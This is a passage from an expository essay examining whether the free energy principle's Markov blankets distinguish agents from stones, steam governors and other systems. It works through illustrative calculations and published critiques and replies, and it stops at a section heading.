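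so the engine slows down in proportion to how far the arms are above ψ₀.

The active inference version starts from a generative model, which Baltieri and colleagues write from the governor's point of view:

ψ = x + z
x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

The governor "observes" the arm angle ψ, which is a noisy reading of a hidden state x of the engine. It "expects" that hidden state to return to ψ₀ at a rate α. The terms z and w are Gaussian noise with precisions π_z and π_w. If μ is the governor's estimate of x, and μ′ is its estimate of how fast x is changing, then up to a constant the free energy is

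F = ½ π_z (ψ − μ)² + ½ π_w (μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²

Perception lowers F by adjusting μ, and action lowers it by changing ψ. Baltieri and colleagues then make two assumptions. They take α to be very large, so that the estimate μ goes almost immediately to ψ₀ and stays there. They also set the precision π_z to k/I, the learning rate for action to 1, and the effect of action on the arm angle to sin ψ₀. The equation for action becomes

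da/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ · (ψ − ψ₀)

which has exactly the same form as the equation for the flywheel.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the load sets ψ₀ to 60 degrees and k/I is 2. If the arms are 0.1 radians too high, an engineer calculates that the flywheel slows at 2 × 0.866 × 0.1, or about 0.17 radians per second squared. In the language of active inference, a prediction error of 0.1 with a precision of 2 leads to an action of the same size.

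The agreement is less impressive than it looks because, as Baltieri and colleagues make clear, they chose the constants to produce it. Only the product of the precision and the learning rate affects the result, so a governor with a precision of 6 and a learning rate of 1 would behave exactly like one with a precision of 1 and a learning rate of 6. We therefore can't tell from a governor's behaviour how much it "trusts its senses". The estimate μ, which should be the governor's belief about the engine, never moves from ψ₀ and drops out of the equations. Baltieri and colleagues also point out that one could equally call the engine the agent and the governor its environment.

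They conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a "category mistake". The noise terms and the large value of α express a scientist's uncertainty and assumptions, so nobody could find them by taking the machine apart. They compare this with Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electrons. It would be odd to explain the law by saying that each electron calculates its distance from the other and applies the right force. They argue that if virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error, the description may explain little about cognition in particular. They still recommend active inference as a mathematical language that connects control theory, cybernetics and neuroscience.

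One governor near its equilibrium doesn't prove that the method applies to virtually any system, but the method needs little more than a correction proportional to an error, and a great many devices have that. The study is less relevant to Markov blankets, because Baltieri and colleagues write down a generative model directly instead of deriving it from a blanket and a steady state. It therefore bears mainly on the step from "one can describe it as inferring" to "it is an agent". Having such a description is poor evidence of agency if the description is this easy to supply.

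Someone who thinks that brains really contain models can accept this. According to *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a governor is best thought of as *being* a model of its environment from an observer's perspective, whereas brains that implement generative models *have* them. The paper adds that it is reasonable to say a system has a model if this leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made otherwise. The governor fails this test because the active inference equation makes the same predictions as the mechanical one. Kirchhoff and colleagues instead say that an organism *is* a model of its niche, in the sense that a fish's body embodies facts about the flow of water. If being a model is enough to make something an agent, it is hard to exclude the governor.

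### Low entropy, movement and equilibrium

Friston first answered his own question about lifelike behaviour by conjecturing that the blankets of living things are those with minimum entropy. Each of the nested blankets in an animal has its own long-run distribution of states, and so its own entropy. An organism's boundary has to change slowly compared with what lies on either side of it, because a boundary that kept rearranging itself would let inside and outside interact directly.

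Friston called this minimum-entropy criterion speculative, and it doesn't separate the living from the non-living. If "minimum" means the lowest entropy of all blankets anywhere, only one blanket qualifies. If it means the lowest within each system, a stone has one too. Saying that living things have low-entropy blankets doesn't help either. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is ½ ln(2πeσ²), where σ² is its variance. A stone whose surface temperature has a variance of 1 has an entropy of 1.42 nats, and a stone deep in a cave, with a variance of 0.01, has −0.88 (the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative). The cave stone would then be more lifelike. The figures also depend on the units, since measuring in tenths of a degree adds 2.30 nats to both. There is therefore no natural way to compare the temperature of a stone's surface with, for example, the voltage across a cell membrane.

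Friston noticed the problem with stones himself. He wrote that minimum entropy isn't enough to characterise life, because biological systems act on their environment, "unlike a petrified stone with low entropy". Living systems keep moving through their states but return repeatedly to a limited number of them. He thought the solenoidal flow behind this movement, which his proof had largely ignored, might be the key to characterising life. Requiring such flow rules out a motionless stone, but not a pendulum clock, which also circulates for years through a small set of states.

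Denying that a stone acts is also harder than it seems. In *Between pebbles and organisms*, van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) call the worry about stones the "pebble challenge" and point out that a stone affects its surroundings, for instance by releasing heat. In a note, they explain how one could sort a pebble's molecules into the four groups. The molecules on the surface are sensory states, those just beneath are active states, the rest of the pebble is internal, and everything outside it is external. The active molecules and the outside affect each other only through the surface.

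Friston and colleagues' later requirement that active and internal states each outnumber sensory states does little to exclude stones. Take a cubic pebble with 100 molecules along each edge. It has 58,808 sensory molecules on its surface and 56,456 in the next layer, so it narrowly fails if only that layer counts as active. But the rules about direct influence don't prevent us from counting the two layers beneath the surface as active. That gives 110,608 active molecules and leaves 830,584 internal ones, so the pebble passes. The labels alone therefore don't exclude it, though it may still lack the statistical independence that a Markov blanket requires.

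Friston and Stephan had offered another answer in 2007, which van Es and Kirchhoff quote. A plant exchanges matter and energy with its environment and stays away from equilibrium, whereas a stone is "largely at equilibrium". The physical difference is real, and this is probably the best of the early answers for stones. But it would still count pendulum clocks, which run on falling weights or wound springs, and working steam engines as agents.

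### Models that reach into the future

Kirchhoff and colleagues give a more ambitious reply, dividing active inference into a "mere" kind, which pendulums perform when they synchronize, and an "adaptive" kind, which lets an organism change its own relation to its surroundings. They think the adaptive kind requires a generative model with temporal depth, meaning one that covers the future consequences of the system's own actions. The system must then choose the action with the lowest *expected* free energy, which is a score for a course of action based on how surprising its likely outcomes would be and how much uncertainty they would resolve.

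They illustrate this with an animal that can't swim, standing near a river. Suppose animals of its kind spend only a thousandth of their time in water, so that being in water has a surprise of 6.91 nats. If walking along the edge carries a 10 per cent risk of falling in, the expected surprise is about 0.69 nats. If keeping well back cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent, the expected surprise falls to about 0.008 nats. (These numbers are illustrative and leave out the value of learning what water is like, which Kirchhoff and colleagues say might tempt an animal that had never encountered any.) An ordinary pendulum makes no such comparison. To perform adaptive active inference, it would have to jump from beam to beam, looking for one whose small movements revealed another pendulum.

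Part of their argument for this distinction doesn't work. They say that the pendulums form a Markov chain, in which the past affects the future only through the present, and are therefore "enslaved" by their here-and-now. But the free energy principle's starting equation has the same property when the noise is independent of its own past. An animal that remembers a river carries the memory in the present state of its brain, so it too can have this property. They also say that influences in a Markov chain run in only one direction, but the two pendulums fall into step because each affects the other.

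This objection does not defeat the requirement for a model of the future, which does seem to exclude stones and clocks. But it is hard to tell when a system has such a model. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that after a few generations of natural selection, the descendants of animals that drowned will keep away from the river. Selection could achieve this by giving them a reflex to turn round on wet ground, without any comparison of possible futures. If an animal with this reflex counts as having a deep model because it behaves *as if* it had one, then the governor's defenders can make the same argument for the governor. If only an actual comparison of options counts, many simple organisms may not qualify, although Kirchhoff and colleagues want the condition to cover biological systems in general.

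Their remark about the sea squirt illustrates the second problem. The young sea squirt swims until it attaches itself to a suitable surface, then digests much of its own brain. They present this as adaptive active inference achieving its aim, a world so predictable that mere active inference is enough. But the adult sea squirt is still alive, and it feeds and repairs itself. If it now engages only in mere active inference, as a pendulum does, then life doesn't require adaptive active inference.

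Van Es and Kirchhoff later tried a different condition, taken from enactivism, which explains mind through the self-organisation of living bodies. A system is "operationally closed" if its processes depend on one another to keep going. In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs. The closure is "precarious" if the processes would run down without this mutual support. A pebble has no network of processes that sustain one another, so it fails the test however one labels its molecules.

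This was a change of position for Kirchhoff. The 2018 paper said that any system with a Markov blanket would embody processes of self-generation, and it used the blanket to define operational closure statistically. In the 2021 paper, a pebble can have a blanket without being operationally closed. Van Es and Kirchhoff instead describe closure as a network of several systems with blankets, each of which enables the others. Whether the whole system is alive now depends on how these parts sustain one another.

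### Quantum systems as agents

Fields and colleagues respond to the charge by extending the principle even further. They begin with an isolated quantum system and divide it into two parts, A and B. If the interaction between A and B is weak compared with what goes on inside each, then for a limited time they are approximately separable, which means that they are not entangled and each has a definite state of its own. Everything that they exchange then crosses the boundary between them as answers to yes-or-no questions. Fields and colleagues write the interaction energy as

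H_AB = β k_B T · Σ αᵢ Mᵢ

Each Mᵢ is a measurement with two possible outcomes, −1 and 1. The weights αᵢ add up to one, and the factor in front, which contains the temperature T and Boltzmann's constant k_B, sets the amount of energy exchanged. One can picture the boundary as a row of bits that A writes and B reads, and then B writes and A reads. This row acts as the Markov blanket. Writing counts as action and reading as sensation, so A's actions are B's sensations.

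The criterion doesn't depend on life, size or even a location in space. Fields and colleagues apply the free energy principle to quantum fields and say that it holds in principle from the Planck scale, the smallest in physics, up to cosmological scales. They grant that a principle covering all "things" greatly weakens the traditional distinction between cognition and mere physical dynamics, and with it the distinction between agents and objects. They don't see this as a problem. Many quantum theorists already call any physical system an "observer", and on that view a stone observes its surroundings.

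They do keep a distinction between trivial and nontrivial agents. The bits on the boundary are interchangeable as far as the interaction is concerned. A nontrivial agent is a system whose internal dynamics break this symmetry by treating some bits differently from others. It may, for example, monitor one group of bits, use a second group as memory, and draw energy from a third without monitoring it. A trivial agent does none of this and corresponds to an "inert" system with no internal information processing to speak of. (Friston and others have since worked out a finer classification of particles.)

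The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply. Fields and colleagues say that B can't detect how A divides up the boundary, because the interaction between them stays the same whether or not A's internal dynamics break the symmetry. They add that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system implements a particular frame of reference for its measurements. An observer who sees only what crosses the boundary therefore can't tell a nontrivial agent from an inert one. It also isn't obvious that a real stone would be inert. Heat arriving at its top affects different parts of its interior from heat arriving underneath, and it would take a further argument to show that this doesn't count as treating some bits differently.

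### Does the blanket do any of the work?

Each of these replies adds something to the blanket in order to exclude the unwanted cases. The additions have different effects:

| Condition added to the blanket | Excludes a stone? | Excludes pendulum clocks? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum entropy | no | no |
| Constant movement within a limited set of states | yes | no |
| Being far from equilibrium | yes | no |
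| A model of the consequences of one's own actions | yes, if "as if" models don't count | yes, if "as if" models don't count |
| Precarious operational closure | yes | yes |
| Treating parts of the boundary differently | unclear | unclear |

The two conditions that deal with both stones and clocks are also easy to state without Markov blankets. Enactivists were writing about operational closure decades before anyone connected it with the free energy principle, and no one needs to test variables for conditional independence before asking whether an animal compares the outcomes of its options. Bruineberg and colleagues present this as a dilemma for people who want to draw philosophical conclusions from Markov blankets. These people can keep to the original statistical concept, which is harmless but settles nothing about minds or organisms, or they can add premises. The conclusions then depend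 mostly on the added premises and can't be said to follow from the mathematics of the blanket.

A defender can answer that the blanket is meant only to identify which states belong to a system, which we need to know before asking whether the system plans or sustains itself. A blanket would then be necessary for being an agent but not sufficient, and the overbreadth charge doesn't count against that claim. But the defender would have to withdraw the suggestion that we can think of *any* system with a blanket as an agent, or else use "agent" to mean nothing more than "system with a blanket".

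Other defenders say that a general principle doesn't have to separate living things from non-living ones. Fields and colleagues describe self-organisation as a "ubiquitous feature" of physical systems stable enough for us to call them things, so on their view it would be strange if the principle applied only to organisms. Friston and colleagues' comparison with the principle of least action suggests the same answer. That principle covers both a thrown stone and a flying bird, and nobody considers this a fault. The differences between the stone and the bird come from the details put into the equations. For the free energy principle, those details are the generative model of a particular system.

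This defence works for the principle as mathematics but not for the claim about agents, because physicists don't call a stone an agent for obeying the principle of least action. It also fits badly with Friston's 2013 paper, in which he described life as "an inevitable and emergent property" of any ergodic system with a Markov blanket. Van Es and Kirchhoff accept that the principle's wide scope may be a virtue, but they point out that a theory that applies equally well to pebbles can't unify biology until someone adds an account of what organisms do that pebbles don't.

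## Can a classification of particles separate agents from other things?

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, try to separate agents from stones using the mathematics alone. They accept that stones have blankets, but sort things that have them into kinds, according to which influences are missing and how much noise there is. One kind, the "strange" particle, looks as if it infers its own actions, and they suggest that strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour. If the classification works, having a blanket is not enough to make a stone an agent. They also reject panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind.

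### From states to paths

The versions of the theory described so far start from the probability of finding a system in a particular state. The new version starts from the probability of a whole path, meaning the sequence of states that a system passes through over some period. With one variable and noise of strength Γ,

p(path | starting point) ∝ exp(−A), where A = ∫ (dx/dt − f(x))² / 4Γ dt

Physicists call A the action of the path, a term that has nothing to do with active states. The bracket compares how fast the system moves with the flow f(x), which is how fast it would move without noise. (The full formula has another term, but it is the same for every path if the flow is linear.)

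The core of the stone in the earlier example shows how this works. Suppose the surface stays 2 degrees above its average, so that the core drifts towards 1, and the core starts at 0. With Γ = 1, three possible paths over one unit of time compare as follows:

| Path of the core temperature | Action | Probability density relative to the likeliest path |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the flow up to 0.63 | 0 | 1 |
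| Stays at 0 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Falls steadily to −1 | 1.58 | 0.21 |

The path of least action is the most likely one, on which the noise stays at zero. The principle of least action therefore lets a modeller calculate what a particle will most probably do, given what happens at its boundary, but it doesn't add a force or a purpose.

Working with paths has two advantages. First, it removes the need for a steady state, an assumption critics had questioned because organisms can change dramatically during their lives and remain the same organisms. Pagnoni (2023), in the favourable commentary *An exciting path ahead*, counts this as an answer to those critics. Second, it repairs the weak step in the 2013 argument, where missing influences didn't guarantee a blanket, because past fluctuations that have vanished from the blanket's present state still appear in its full history. The probability of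 a path is a product of four factors, one for each group of states. The factors for external and sensory states don't contain internal states, and the factors for active and internal states don't contain external ones. Inside and outside are therefore independent given the blanket's history, as long as their noise and starting points are independent.

The division into sensory and active states is essential here. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, say that a blanket is also guaranteed when internal and external states both act on an undivided boundary, but this isn't true in general. If a boundary variable responds to the sum of an internal and an external state, knowing how it moved makes the two states dependent, just as knowing that the pavement is wet makes rain and the sprinkler dependent.

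The path version also has a weakness. Friston and colleagues describe a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and higher rates of change at one moment. An object at 2 metres, moving at 3 metres per second and slowing by 1 metre per second squared, will be at about 3.4 metres half a second later. Such extrapolations work only for a while. Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024), in *From Physics to Sentience*, object that the theory assumes an unchanging flow over a "relevant" interval without saying how long that is or how much change would matter. The assumption may be reasonable for a caterpillar over a minute, but is much harder to defend over a period that includes its metamorphosis.

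### Inert, active and strange particles

The classification makes three distinctions:

| Kind | Defining condition | Opposite kind |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | It has no active states | Active |
| Conservative | Noise in its own states is negligible | Dissipative |
| Strange | Its active states don't directly influence its internal states | Ordinary |

In an inert stone, the air and the surface may influence each other, and the surface influences the core, but the core influences only itself. An active particle has the full loop described earlier, from the outside through the sensory, internal and active states and back. In an ordinary active particle, the active states also influence the internal states directly. A strange particle lacks this direct influence, so its active states can affect its internal states only through its sensory states.

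Real stones don't fit the inert pattern well, because a warm core also heats the surface. Under the rules of the partition, the surface temperature then can't be a sensory state, because the core acts on it, or an active state, because the air does too. The three-temperature stone therefore has a Markov blanket but no place in the classification. One could count the layer beneath the surface as active, following van Es and Kirchhoff's scheme for pebbles, but Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define active states as ones that act directly on the outside, which a buried layer doesn't do. If we count the layer as active anyway, the stone becomes an active particle, but an ordinary rather than a strange one, because heat flows from the layer back into the core. The requirement of strangeness therefore excludes stones even when they aren't inert.

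### How a particle can "infer" its own actions

Friston and colleagues also define strange particles as conservative. They assume that the particle is large and that the description is coarse enough for noise in its blanket and interior to average out. The internal states of a strange particle respond only to the sensory states and to each other. Without noise, the sensory history and the initial internal states therefore determine all later internal states. Someone who knows the sensory history can learn nothing more about the interior by looking at the active states.

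The sensory states alone thus form a Markov blanket, separating the internal states from both the external and the active states. This would not hold if the interior were noisy, because random fluctuations in the internal states would affect the particle's actions, which would then carry information about the interior that the sensory history did not.

The argument from blankets to beliefs can now run as before, with the active states added to the things inferred. In an ordinary particle, the internal path stands for a belief about the outside, given both the sensory and the active paths. In a strange particle, it stands for a joint belief about the outside and the particle's own actions, given the sensory path alone:

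q(η, a) = p(η, a | s)

This requires a map from internal paths to beliefs. Friston and colleagues conjecture that such a map exists for strange particles in general, but have not proved it. If it does, one can describe the particle as expecting to act in a certain way and then doing so, which they associate with "apparent autonomy or agency".

Strange particles have agency only in a weak sense. In Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's example, a fish looks to an observer as if it is searching for food, but from the fish's point of view the water carries it along "in a fortuitous and benevolent way" that brings food to its mouth. The fish has beliefs about its movements but no belief that it causes them. They say that such a particle has agency in the sense that its active paths depend on its internal ones. But this is equally true of an ordinary active particle, so a particle needn't be strange to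 have agency in that sense. Sheikhbahaee and colleagues also complain that the paper uses "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. They want to distinguish systems driven by meaningful internal dynamics from systems that plan in order to reach goals they explicitly represent.

### Is a steam governor strange?

The Watt governor is a useful test of whether strangeness keeps out simple artefacts. The following version is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. It treats the engine's speed η as external, the spindle's speed s as sensory, the angle of the arms μ as internal and the opening of the valve a as active, and it measures each as a departure from its normal value:

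```
engine     dη/dt = a − η + noise
spindle    ds/dt = −5(s − η)
arms       dμ/dt = −2(μ − s)
valve      da/dt = −(a + μ)
```

The valve affects the engine, so the governor is active. Assuming the linkage is light enough that the valve doesn't push back on the arms, the equation for the arms doesn't contain the valve's state, a, so the governor is strange. Only the engine has noise, from its changing load, so the governor is also conservative.

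The map to beliefs also exists. Rearranging the third equation gives s = μ + ½ dμ/dt. If the arms are 1 unit above normal and rising at 0.4 units per second, the spindle must be 1.2 units above normal. The path of the arms therefore determines the path of the spindle, and with it the correct posterior over the engine's speed and the valve's position, so the theory counts the governor as inferring both.

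There is very little uncertainty about the position of the governor's valve, though. The valve has no noise, so the movements of the arms determine its position except for the effect of its starting position, which shrinks to less than 1 per cent after five seconds. More generally, in any strange particle without noise, the sensory path and the starting states completely determine the actions, so uncertainty about the actions can come only from uncertainty about the starting states.

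Friston and colleagues' later requirement that internal and active states each outnumber sensory ones would exclude the four-variable version of the governor. But the governor would meet the requirement if we listed both arms separately and counted the linkage as well as the valve, since it would then have two internal states, two active states and one sensory state.

How much this matters depends on how we read the classification. Friston and colleagues say only that strange kinds "may be apt" for describing sentient behaviour, which allows that many strange particles aren't sentient. On that reading, the governor shows only that strangeness isn't sufficient for sentience, and that something else must separate animals from regulators. The governor is a counterexample to Pagnoni's stronger reading, on which strange particles correspond to "the category of sentient beings", whose models must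 include beliefs about the consequences of their actions and so a sense of self that extends through time.

### Organisms that may fail the test

Strangeness may not be necessary for agency either. The bacterium *E. coli* finds its own food by swimming in straight runs broken by tumbles, which come at irregular times because the motors that turn its flagella switch direction at random. A single bacterium's active states are therefore noisy, so it isn't conservative and doesn't meet the definition of a strange particle, although a steam governor does.

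Friston and colleagues note that one can turn a noisy particle into a conservative one by counting its noise as external. This creates a new problem in the bacterium's case, because external states may not act directly on active ones, so the noise could reach the motors only through something we counted as sensory. Alternatively, one could average over many tumbles and describe only their rate. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston defends this kind of coarser description with the example of an astronomer who treats the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. He says that description is exact at the scale of orbits. But averaging over the bacterium's tumbles leaves out the individual turns that we wanted to explain as its actions.

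Larger animals raise a different problem. Working muscles release lactate, which travels through the blood into the brain. If we treat the muscles as active states and the brain as internal, and leave out the blood, the muscles act directly on the brain and the animal is ordinary rather than strange. Listing the blood's chemistry as sensory doesn't fix this, because the brain also acts on the blood, for instance by releasing hormones into it, and internal states may not act directly on sensory ones. A defender can fairly reply that, for many purposes, these chemical routes are negligible compared with nerves, but then someone has to decide which influences to ignore before an animal counts as strange.

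The classification can also change when the physical facts stay the same. Suppose an engineer adds an electrical sensor that reports the position of the governor's valve to the valve's controller. If we list the sensor's voltage as a variable, the valve affects the voltage, which affects the controller. The voltage is a sensory state, so the particle is still strange. But the voltage follows the valve almost instantly, so a modeller may reasonably leave it out. In that model, the valve acts directly on the controller, so the same device is ordinary.

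Choosing a different particle within a system has a similar effect. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025) treats the interior of a particle as a collection of overlapping smaller particles, where a state that is internal to one can be external to another. A network and one of its units can therefore differ in whether their actions are hidden from their interiors, and the classification doesn't determine which of the two we should consider.

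### Does planning follow from strangeness?

An animal that plans compares possible actions before it takes one. Kirchhoff and colleagues treated this comparison as the mark of adaptive active inference and used expected free energy to score the actions. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) tries to connect planning with paths by applying the same score to whole paths. The probability of each course of action is proportional to exp(−G), where G is its expected free energy. If one course has a G of 1 nat and its only alternative has a G of 2 nats, an agent following this rule would choose the first with a probability of about 0.73.

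A blanket and missing influences are probably not enough to produce such an agent. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces the form of expected free energy to the path formulation, but also says that planning emerges "by placing priors over paths". Such a prior assumes that the agent will favour courses of action with low expected free energy. Engineers make such additions openly. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) recovers planning from ordinary variational free energy after adding two sorts of prior to the agent's model, one for the states it prefers and one that rewards gathering information.

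*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) shows mathematically that minimising variational free energy doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to explore. Expected free energy isn't a proper variational free energy, because it lacks one of the distributions it should contain. Restoring that distribution makes the terms for the unreliability of observations cancel exactly. The paper recovers expected free energy by imposing a constraint on information instead. These results concern the design of planning agents, so they don't rule out a physical derivation for some natural particles.

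Some recent papers drop the restriction to strange particles. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the principle to product design, says that active states minimise expected free energy and that this governs "future-directed, goal-seeking behavior". Taken literally, this would make any particle with active states a planner, including the stone if its second layer counts. In the governor, the valve follows the arms, and nothing in the machine compares that movement with an alternative. A modeller could still assign an expected free energy to every movement the valve might have made, but the modeller would be making the comparison, not the governor.

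### Beliefs about beliefs

The example of the fish that doesn't know it is swimming suggests that an agent must also have beliefs about its own internal states. In *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024) call a particle with beliefs about its beliefs "metacognitive". In that short commentary, every other particle is cognitive. In their longer paper, anything with a blanket is a particle, but it is cognitive only if its internal paths also stand for beliefs about the outside. Fields and colleagues don't make this distinction in their 2025 paper.

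Sandved-Smith and Da Costa describe a passive and an active form of metacognition. In the passive form, a higher level of internal states acts directly on a lower level, but the lower level can affect the higher one only through the particle's blanket. The higher level can then represent a belief about the lower level, based on what the senses receive. Their example is someone who suddenly can't taste coffee, is surprised, and takes this as a sign that something is wrong.

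Many common controllers fit the passive pattern. They keep a running total of past errors, which influences a faster part of the controller. The faster part affects the total only through the outside world, by changing the next sensor reading. Without noise, the sensor reading can be calculated exactly from the rate at which the total changes, so the total can stand for a belief about the faster part. Adding a running total to the governor would give it beliefs about its beliefs in the technical sense, although few people would call it introspective.

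The active form is more demanding because it needs a particle inside a particle, with a second blanket between the two levels. The inner particle has active states of its own, which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call mental actions. These can alter the outer particle's beliefs, for instance by raising the precision it gives to a signal, much as attention might. The number of layers is limited, because each one makes the system's beliefs more complex and must improve its predictions enough to justify that. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa conjecture that there is always an innermost "cognitive core" whose states are not the object of any further belief. The active form may still include some artefacts. A self-tuning controller, which monitors its own working and adjusts how strongly it responds to errors, has much the same structure. It is unclear whether it would qualify, since Sandved-Smith and Da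 Costa leave the exact conditions for metacognitive beliefs to future work.

They use the nested structure to define a *sense* of agency, as distinct from agency itself. The inner particle has a belief about the outer particle's internal path, and each possible internal path represents a belief about the outer particle's active path. Together, these beliefs give a joint distribution over internal and active paths. The strength of the sense of agency is the mutual information between internal and active paths under that distribution.

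Suppose the inner particle assigns equal probability to two internal paths. One stands for a belief that the hand is moving left with probability 0.9, and the other for a belief that this probability is 0.1. The mutual information is then 0.37 nats. If both paths stood for a probability of 0.5, it would be zero.

This measure isn't specific to control. If the belief were "it is raining" instead of "the hand is moving left", the calculation would still give 0.37 nats, but nobody would call the result a sense of control over the weather. The number measures how much a belief varies with the internal state that carries it, and beliefs about anything vary in this way. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa build a joint distribution over internal and external paths in the same way and propose it as a basis for the sense of being *separate* from the world. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it can't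 show whether the internal path causes the movement or is only correlated with it. A measure of felt control would need to represent what would happen if the internal path were different.

The proposal at least leads to an experiment. In the "squares task", people move a control and try to work out which of several squares on a screen responds to them. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that their measure will correlate with how participants behave as they work this out. To classify a molecule or a mouse, they say, researchers would have to infer its dynamics from recordings of it and its surroundings, and check whether those dynamics have the required structure.

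## Does the mathematics show that internal states infer external ones?

The classification of particles, like the arguments before it, depends on the assumption that internal states stand for beliefs about external ones. Even for a system with a steady state and a Markov blanket, this still has to be proved. Several researchers have checked the proof and found that some steps fail, and defenders of the principle have changed its claims in response.

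### Gaps in the 2013 argument

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) examined Friston's 2013 argument step by step. They took their counterexamples from linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables plus Gaussian noise. The steady state of such a system is also Gaussian, so they could calculate everything exactly. One linear system in which a step fails is enough to show that the step doesn't hold in general.

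Biehl and colleagues began with the blanket itself, which the 2013 paper expressed as a set of missing influences (sparse coupling) and later papers express as conditional independence. They proved that neither condition implies the other. In one example, with a single variable in each of the four groups, all the forbidden influences are absent and all the permitted ones have a strength of −2/3, but the external and internal variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket. In another, the external and internal variables influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, but are independent given the blanket because the influences cancel out.

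Other researchers have accepted this to different degrees. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) accepts that sparse coupling doesn't generally give the steady state a blanket, and defines objects by their paths instead. But De Vries still writes that the blanket condition ensures that internal and active states have no direct coupling to external ones.

For the rest of their critique, Biehl and colleagues assumed both conditions. The next step describes how the internal states move on average. Written out in full, their flow is

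f_μ = (Q_μμ − Γ_μμ) ∇_μ ℑ + Q_μa ∇_a ℑ + Q_μs ∇_s ℑ

where ℑ is the surprise of the system's own states. The terms with Q_μa and Q_μs come from solenoidal flow that couples the internal states to the active and sensory ones. The 2013 paper left out both terms, and the 2019 monograph left out the one with Q_μs. Biehl and colleagues constructed a system that meets both blanket conditions but in which these terms don't vanish, so neither of the shorter equations is correct in general.

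The free energy lemma can fail even where the shorter equations hold. It requires a belief q, set by the internal states alone, whose divergence from the posterior stays the same when the internal and active states change. Suppose the active variable a pushes the external variable with a strength of ½, and nothing else in the system interacts. The expected external state is then a/4, but q can't depend on a, so it can't change with it. If q is the correct posterior when a is 0, its divergence is about 0.47 nats when a is 4, and no other choice of q keeps the divergence constant. Biehl and colleagues note that the lemma becomes true if q may also depend on the blanket, but only trivially, because one can then define q as the posterior.

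Their last counterexample concerns Friston's claim that the divergence must be zero. The external, sensory, active and internal variables form a chain, in that order, and each interacts with its neighbours with a strength of ½ in both directions. Given the blanket, the external variable has a mean of s/2 and a variance of 1, where s is the sensory variable. Now let q be a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whatever the internal state is. Its divergence from the posterior is s²/8, which doesn't depend on the active or internal variable, so the lemma holds even though this "belief" never responds to anything. But the divergence is 2 nats when s is 4 and 12.5 nats when s is 10, and it has no upper limit.

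Biehl and colleagues conclude that the 2013 argument gives no reason to say that internal states appear to have solved a problem of Bayesian inference. They add that this doesn't rule out the general ideas behind the free energy principle.

### A narrower principle

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that some of the critique's observations "are correct and none confound" the principle. They agreed that sparse coupling and conditional independence don't imply each other, and stated a restriction that early papers had left out. The principle applies only to blankets that arise under sparse coupling, so a system must meet both conditions. Because of this omission, they found much of the critique "completely understandable".

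They also described a kind of flow that guarantees both conditions. Solenoidal flow may couple external states to sensory states and internal states to active states, but it may not couple one pair to the other. External and active states must also be independent given all the other states, and so must sensory and internal states.

These requirements exclude the system in which the active variable pushes the external one, because solenoidal flow couples the two, but the chain with the unresponsive belief meets all of them. Friston, Da Costa and Parr answer that the size of the divergence doesn't matter, because adding a constant of any size to the free energy leaves its slopes, and therefore the system's motion, unchanged. They are right about the motion, but if the constant can be any size, the motion alone gives us no reason to think that the internal states represent the external ones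 accurately, or at all.

The more important change is that, in the later versions, the belief is carried by the expected internal state, given the blanket, and not by the internal state at any particular moment. Friston, Da Costa and Parr say that the critics overlooked this, but admit that the 2013 paper didn't specify it. But Biehl and colleagues had briefly discussed the newer version. They regarded it as a different proposal, which their counterexamples don't affect but which has another problem. The expected internal state is a function of the blanket, so it can't contain any information about the outside that the blanket lacks.

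In the earlier example of the stone, the surface shares about 0.35 nats of information with the air. The expected core temperature shares the same amount, because it is half the surface temperature. The actual core temperature shares 0.05 nats. It is hard to see why we should credit the core, and not the surface, with this belief.

### A clash with the synchronisation map

The new restriction also creates a difficulty when combined with the theorem by Da Costa and colleagues. That theorem requires a synchronisation map, which exists only if blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats the condition unchanged.

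In the chain, the expected external state is s/2 and the expected internal state is a/2. Two blanket states with the same a but different values of s therefore have the same expected internal state but different expected external states, so there is no map from expected internal states to expected external ones. In every linear system with sparse coupling and the restricted solenoidal flow, the expected external state depends only on the sensory states, and the expected internal state only on the active ones. These systems therefore have no such map either, unless their external states are unrelated to the rest of the system.

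Friston, Da Costa and Parr give the example of a mercury thermometer. They treat the surrounding temperature as external, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb as sensory, the mercury's volume as active and the height of the column as internal. The height depends on the volume, so it indicates the temperature only because the volume follows the temperature of the bulb almost exactly. If the volume also fluctuated substantially on its own, the same expected height could occur with a warm bulb or a cool one.

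A defender can avoid this problem by leaving the active states out of the blanket, because under the restricted flow the sensory states alone separate inside from outside. In the chain, the expected internal state given s alone is s/3, so the map is multiplication by 1.5. In general, such a map needs at least as many active and internal variables as sensory ones, which fits Friston and colleagues' later requirement that each of these groups outnumber the sensory states. But this approach averages over the system's actions as well as its internal fluctuations, so the expected internal state is even further removed from what the system is doing at any moment.

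### Equal influence in both directions

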